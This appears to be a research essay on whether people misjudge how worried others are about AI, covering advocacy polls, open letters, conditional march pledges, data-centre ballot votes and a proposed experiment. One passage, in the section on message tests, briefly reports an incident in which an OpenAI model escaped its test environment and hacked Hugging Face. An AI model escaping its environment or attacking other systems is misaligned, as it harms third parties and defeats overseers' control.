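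People may also be roughly right about how worried others are. Pluralistic ignorance tends to occur when people hide what they think, and there doesn't seem to be much social penalty for saying you worry about AI. Majorities in both parties want more regulation, and newspapers regularly report that most people are uneasy. Someone who has seen a few of those headlines already knows roughly what a leaflet about public opinion would say.

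A pollster could settle the question at little cost by asking a random half of a sample Quinnipiac's question about human survival and asking the other half to guess how the first half answered. People hedge their guesses, so the average guess could be about 58% even if everyone had an accurate picture of the country. Only an average well below 58%, or above 73%, would suggest that people misjudge what others think. The pollster should also ask about jobs and safety standards this way, since people who misjudge others on one climate question often judge them more accurately on the next. Republicans and Democrats could also be asked to guess about their own party and the other one.

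### Lawmakers, managers and researchers

American congressional staff and German politicians both underestimated public support for climate measures, so a similar error about AI would not be surprising. *How New Issues Become Polarized* uses answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states to examine how a new issue like AI becomes partisan. But no study found so far compares lawmakers' guesses about voters' views on AI with what voters say. The error would be easiest to make about Republican voters. Legislators may assume that these voters oppose regulation on principle, but 53% of them think the government has done too little about AI.

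Executives seem to overestimate how enthusiastic their employees are about AI. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, surveyed 1,400 American employees. Seventy-six percent of executives said their employees were enthusiastic about adopting AI, but only 31% of employees without management duties were.

The two figures can't be used to calculate how much executives overestimate their employees' enthusiasm, because the 76% is a share of executives, not an estimate of how many employees are enthusiastic. An executive might have said yes with half the staff in mind, or only a few. The executives probably are too optimistic, and the figures do show that people in charge can err in the opposite direction from the participants in the June study, who thought others were less keen on AI than they were.

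People in the AI industry can disagree with the public and still know what it thinks, despite their reputation for being out of touch. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Eileen Yam of Pew, writes that the public holds many beliefs that are virtually nonexistent in Silicon Valley, but this describes a difference of opinion. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Those who say this must believe that the public worries quite a lot.

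The best data on second-order beliefs about AI come from NLP specialists, who were guessing about their colleagues' views rather than the public's. In mid-2022, Michael and colleagues asked them whether they agreed with various statements, and then what share of their colleagues would agree. The results cover 327 active researchers, about 5% of those who qualified, and many had heard of the survey through Twitter.

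On several of the questions closest to public risk, their guesses were accurate on average. Fifty-eight percent thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey deliberately left undefined, should be a priority for the field, and the guesses showed a similar split. Fifty-nine percent thought it unethical to release a system that people can easily misuse, and the average guess was 57%. Forty-one percent wanted governments to regulate NLP systems. The average guess was again about right, but almost a third of the respondents thought that no more than one in five of their colleagues would agree. As with the Hong Kong students, learning the true figure would have surprised many people without changing the average guess much.

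They did much worse on a technical question. Only 17% believed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in their field, but the average guess was 47%. Hedging would have produced a guess of about 27%. The researchers suggest that the popular discussion of scaling at the time did not reflect what most specialists thought, which would be another case of a loud minority making its view seem more common than it was.

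The specialists also underestimated how many of their colleagues thought the field would do good in future. The true figure was 87%, and the average guess was more than 15 points lower. Michael and colleagues suspect this was because pessimists were too prominent in public debate. Hedging alone could explain a gap of this size, but the direction matches the June study, in which people also thought others were less positive about AI than they were.

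Respondents who were more confident in their guesses were not more accurate. Those who were completely confident had the largest average error, 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident. Legislators and campaigners who feel sure they know what the public thinks about AI therefore also have reason to check.

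## Using figures on public concern to prompt action on AI

Advocacy groups already publish figures on Americans' worry about AI in the hope of prompting action, though they don't know whether Americans misjudge how worried others are. They use polls, open letters and conditional pledges, which are based on different ideas about what keeps people from acting.

### Polls by advocacy groups

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters. Readers can learn from the title alone that a majority wants AI safety rules. One chart shows voters as 100 squares, 86 of which represent those who want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems.

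The institute, an American research and polling group, says it ran the survey because policymakers are deciding how to oversee the technology. If legislators underestimate public support for AI rules, as congressional staff did for carbon rules, such a poll could have an effect by reaching only a few hundred people, even if voters' beliefs about each other's views stayed the same. But a legislator also wants to know how many voters would turn against her over AI, and the share who favour a rule is a poor guide to that.

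In most of the policy questions, voters chose between two options or said they were unsure.

| First option | Second option | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | A ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
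| A ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose to ban more powerful AI, and an opponent that 21% did. Anyone who hears only one of these figures will get the wrong idea of what other voters want. The no-regulation option was also easy to beat, because it put all responsibility for illegal activity on users.

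The institute publishes every question in full and discloses that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on which of eight wordings it used. But under one heading it claims that more than 65% of Republicans supported every oversight measure it tested, although its own figures for Republicans include 61% support for government-led safety standards and 49% for coordinating standards with allies.

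Some of its other questions asked voters to agree or disagree with a statement, which tends to inflate agreement. One statement combined two claims, that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Eighty-four percent agreed, but voters who accepted only one claim had no way to say so.

In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, calls its poll results a "clear mandate" for policymakers. Of the 2,000 American adults polled, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

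Participants first read short explanations of terms such as "superhuman AI". This is a sensible way to ask about something unfamiliar, but it means that the 64% describes people who had just been briefed. Someone who reads the figure may assume that their neighbours already hold this view, then find that most of them have never thought about it.

The advocacy groups are probably right that most Americans want more regulation, since Quinnipiac found much the same. A figure from a pollster with no stake in the debate would still be better for a message to the public, because sceptical readers would have less reason to dismiss it.

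Campaigners can defend these messages by arguing that correcting a false belief with a true figure respects people, because it informs them and leaves the decision to them. This is a good defence if people hold the false belief, which nobody has established for concern about AI. The defence also requires campaigners to publish figures that weaken their case. If Americans turned out to overestimate how many others worry about AI, a group that corrected only underestimates would mislead its audience even if all its figures were true.

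### Open letters and statements

Unlike an anonymous poll, an open letter names the people who share a concern. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised the statement to create common knowledge of how many experts took the danger seriously. Experts who had kept quiet for fear of sounding hysterical could now see who agreed with them, and they knew that their colleagues could see it too.

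*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that the statement had little visible effect on Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked briefly at a low level when it came out. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. But people can support a rule without looking it up, and the statement may have had more influence among experts and politicians. Nobody appears to have asked either group, before and after the statement, what they thought their colleagues believed.

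Unlike most public opinion, experts' signatures are also evidence that the danger is real, because some of the people who signed in 2023 build these systems. If members of the public are concerned because they read those people's warnings, a campaigner who cites public concern as further proof of danger counts the same warnings twice. Public concern can show that safety rules would be popular, but campaigners need other evidence to show that AI is dangerous.

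In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans. By June 2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatures, which it checks by email and filters for spam and duplicates. Even if every signer were American, that would be only about one American adult in 2,000. The institute's poll, published the same month as the statement, suggests that about two in three hold a similar view. Most of them have probably never seen the statement, so the low number of signatures doesn't show that they refused to sign. Both sides could still use true figures selectively, with a supporter citing the poll to make the opinion look common and an opponent citing the signatures to make it look rare.

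Some organisers care more about who signs than how many people sign. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) had 908 individual signers, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. In Geoffrey Cohen's experiment, students sided with their party's politicians even when this went against their usual views. A conservative who sees Bannon's name, or a liberal who sees Rice's, may therefore feel freer to agree with the declaration, regardless of how many people in their party already do.

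The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* is perhaps the closest of these to a remedy for pluralistic ignorance. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. An employee may hide her doubts at work and assume that her colleagues have none. She can see from the signatures that others share her doubts, and the signatures are hard to dismiss as insincere because employers can see them too. But people who disagree with an open letter can't record that on it, so she can't tell from the list whether most of her colleagues agree.

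### Pledges that wait for others

A worried person who knows that others agree may still not want to be the only one at a protest. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a page called *March to Stop Superintelligence*, where people can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty against superintelligence. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, because they think a small march can send the wrong message.

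The earlier example of Ana and Ben shows why a condition like this can help. Ana had to be more than 60% sure that Ben would come to the mayor with her, because going alone would cost her 15. Suppose instead that each can make a binding promise to go if the other promises too. If Ben promises, they both go and Ana gains 10. If he doesn't, she stays at home and loses nothing. With a probability p that Ben promises, her expected payoff is

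10p

which is positive however unlikely he is to join.

*Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March* describes a second purpose for the march. A turnout of 100,000 would show politicians in Washington that fear of AI catastrophe is not a fringe concern and that people who speak about it represent many others. The march itself would then provide social norm information.

When the designer wrote this, 711 people had pledged. The designer hoped that once the count passed 1,000, visitors might start to think the march could really happen, and pledges would then grow faster. By 31 May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target of 100,000, and another 1,896 had asked for updates. Visitors who see the count beside the target learn that very few people have joined. MIRI had not yet promoted the march heavily, so these figures are a weak test of the idea. But fear of a small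 turnout can't explain why so few people pledged, because the condition removes that fear.

Readers commenting on the post gave other reasons. Some supported a halt but disagreed with the page's claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. One said the month's notice the organisers promise was too short. Others wanted a target of 10,000, or smaller marches in several cities first. The designer replied that a march of 10,000 would take about as much work and would use up favours from famous people that the organisers would need later. One reader said they would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but not for one of 10,000.

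MIRI tells potential marchers that with 100,000 others pledged, "you can be sure your presence will count". This is doubtful, because one more person makes no visible difference to a crowd of that size and many people who pledge will not come. If they followed through at the same rates as people who planned to protest in the German and Hong Kong experiments, 100,000 pledges would produce marches of about 31,000 and 18,000 respectively. People who pledge on a website may be more reliable than people who answered a survey, but the designer expected most of them to mean only that they would try to come.

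Conditional pledges could work better among a few companies than among 100,000 strangers. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a San Francisco protest whose organisers wanted the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to a pause if every other major company credibly did the same. A company that makes this promise doesn't risk pausing alone. It also can't leave the pause to its competitors, because its refusal would release them from their pledges. However, this means a single company can block the agreement.

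### What the nearest experiments tested

No published experiment found so far has told people accurately how many others are concerned about AI and then measured whether they became more willing to act. Several researchers have tested other messages about AI, and their results are relevant to how people might respond to such a figure.

The message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* comes closest to testing whether figures on public concern prompt action on AI. Its aim was to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from a list of 18, and picked the strongest and weakest in each set. Messages about extinction did worst. Messages about jobs and children did best, and among these, descriptions of a risk did better than appeals to consensus or to what others were doing.

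This result is discouraging for norm information, but the test was not designed to measure its effect. Participants did not guess beforehand what others thought, so nobody knows whether the appeals to consensus corrected any misperceptions. People may also underrate such messages because they fail to notice how much others' opinions influence them. The researchers did not offer anyone a real petition to sign. Because every participant compared the messages with one another, even the weakest could have been better than no message.

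There is evidence that messages about extinction change minds. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms such as job losses and misinformation.

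Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition on responsible AI development and whether people signed one, but their article focuses on beliefs about risk and gives no results for the petition. They have published the data, so another researcher could analyze the signatures without running a new experiment. That analysis would show how frightening headlines affect signing, but not how information about other people's views does.

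Another test concerned the reputation of the people giving a warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals rated a script about AI risk as they listened. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

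In the second version, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not fully explain the better reception. Still, people who doubt the danger is real may need an example more than they need to hear that others believe in it.

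Participants in the first round supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. For instance, a norm campaign could publicize how many people want AI companies to report dangerous incidents without requiring anyone to accept that AI might end humanity.

Argument can also persuade people who are willing to listen. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard, and 96% of those who answered afterwards thought the risk should be a global priority. People who attend such events are not typical of the country, so judging national concern by their answers would greatly overestimate it.

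### What people have already done

Votes in November 2026 suggest that at least some Americans act on their concern about AI when they have an easy opportunity. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need to train and run their systems. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters overall rejected data centre development.

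Most of these voters seem to have had motives other than fear of losing control of AI. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Mahoney also describes anger about pollution and water use, and demands for a say in what gets built nearby. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* lists electricity prices, water, noise and air pollution as the concerns behind earlier signature drives. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure to these concerns, which is closer to a worry about AI itself.

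Residents of Monterey Park, California, voted to ban data centres in June 2026 by 10,321 votes to 1,362. Supporters presented the ban as a way to protect air, drinking water, health and utility rates, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

Concern about AI may still have played some part. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails on the AI systems inside. The guardrails covered safety, security and help for workers, but not electricity or water. Some voters may have cared about AI rules, while others may have assumed that a data centre with "guardrails" would cause fewer local problems.

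The votes are not a fair sample of national opinion either, because citizens' initiatives put more than half of the measures on the ballot, presumably in places where opposition was already strong.

People have also acted on AI in other ways.

| Action | Count | What people had to do | Concerns the organisers stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local votes on data centres, November 2026 | 77% against development | Mark a secret ballot | Bills, pollution, water, local control |
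| Petition against overriding state AI laws | Over 25,000 | Sign a petition | Children, workers, data centres |
| Statement on superintelligence | 134,015 by June 2026 | Sign online | Superintelligence |
| Conditional pledge to march | 1,056 by the end of May 2026 | Promise to travel to Washington | Human extinction |

The second row comes from ARI's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*, in which an advocacy group asks Democrats in Congress to oppose federal plans to override state AI laws. The totals depend heavily on how many people heard of each campaign, so we can't use them to rank how much the public cares about each issue. But large numbers of people signed the superintelligence statement, which suggests that everyday harms aren't the only ones that can move people to act.

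The votes suggest that whether people act depends a great deal on how easy it is and whether they have the opportunity. A voter in a polling booth can act in seconds without anyone knowing her choice, and the outcome affects her own town. She has little reason to fear disapproval, which is the obstacle that norm information is best suited to remove. But the results might remove that fear elsewhere. A resident of Monterey Park who thought she was alone in opposing data centres now knows that 88% of voters agreed with her, and everyone else in the city can know it too. The result is more convincing than any advocacy poll, but it concerns data centres, not superintelligence.

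### The missing experiment

Researchers could test norm information about AI directly, using methods already used for climate change. The donation experiment by Andre and colleagues is a good model. There, people's beliefs about others predicted donations about as strongly as moral values did. An experiment on AI could have five steps.

1. Ask a random sample of Americans whether they want the law to hold AI companies to independent safety standards. Their answers supply the true figure.
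2. Ask new participants for their own view and for a guess at that figure, with a small bonus for accuracy.
3. Show a random third of them the true figure and another third a neutral figure. Show the rest no figure.
4. Offer everyone two real petitions, one for mandatory standards and one against, and count the names on each.
5. Contact everyone again after three months. Ask for a new guess, and offer another action, such as writing to a representative.

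The neutral figure should be a true percentage about AI that is unrelated to public opinion, such as the share of AI research papers that universities publish. If people who see it sign as often as people who see the figure on public concern, then any increase in signing comes from thinking about AI a little longer. The share of Americans who use AI would be a poor choice because readers may mistake use for approval.

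A study could offer participants two petitions, one for action on AI and one against, so that they can't easily guess which answer the researchers want. Signatures on the second would also show whether the figure on public concern had provoked opponents. Participants should have to leave the survey and sign on the petition's own website, because people who say they would sign often don't.

The sample must be large enough to detect a realistic effect. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when a message does nothing, and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real. To compare two equal groups on those terms, the number of people in each must be

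n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. The last column of the table translates each effect into signatures, supposing that 10% of people would sign without seeing a figure.

| Effect in standard deviations | People per group | People in all three groups | Share who sign after seeing the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
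| 0.05 | About 6,270 | About 18,800 | 11.5% |
| 0.10 | About 1,570 | About 4,700 | 13% |

An effect of 0.05 is realistic for this kind of message, so the larger sample is safer. Hoes and Gilardi's biggest experiment had 4,800 people in four groups. If the groups were equal, it could reliably detect effects no smaller than about 0.11. At an assumed $3 per participant, the larger sample would cost about $56,000 before any follow-up. If half the participants did not respond after three months, the researchers would need to start with twice as many to detect an effect of 0.05 at that point.

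An average effect could also hide opposite effects on different people, as it did in Hong Kong. The researchers should therefore decide in advance to compare people who guessed too low with people who guessed too high. If the two kinds of people were equally common, detecting a difference of 0.05 between their responses would take four times as many participants, or about 25,000 per group.

Running the full experiment would be wasteful before a pollster has done the cheaper survey, which asks people to guess how concerned others are about AI. If those guesses are accurate, the researchers could save most of the money, and campaigners would know they need a different message.

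An advocacy group might well pay for such an experiment, since it has the most to gain from the answer. If it does, it should register the plan publicly and promise to publish the result even if seeing the true figure makes people less willing to sign.
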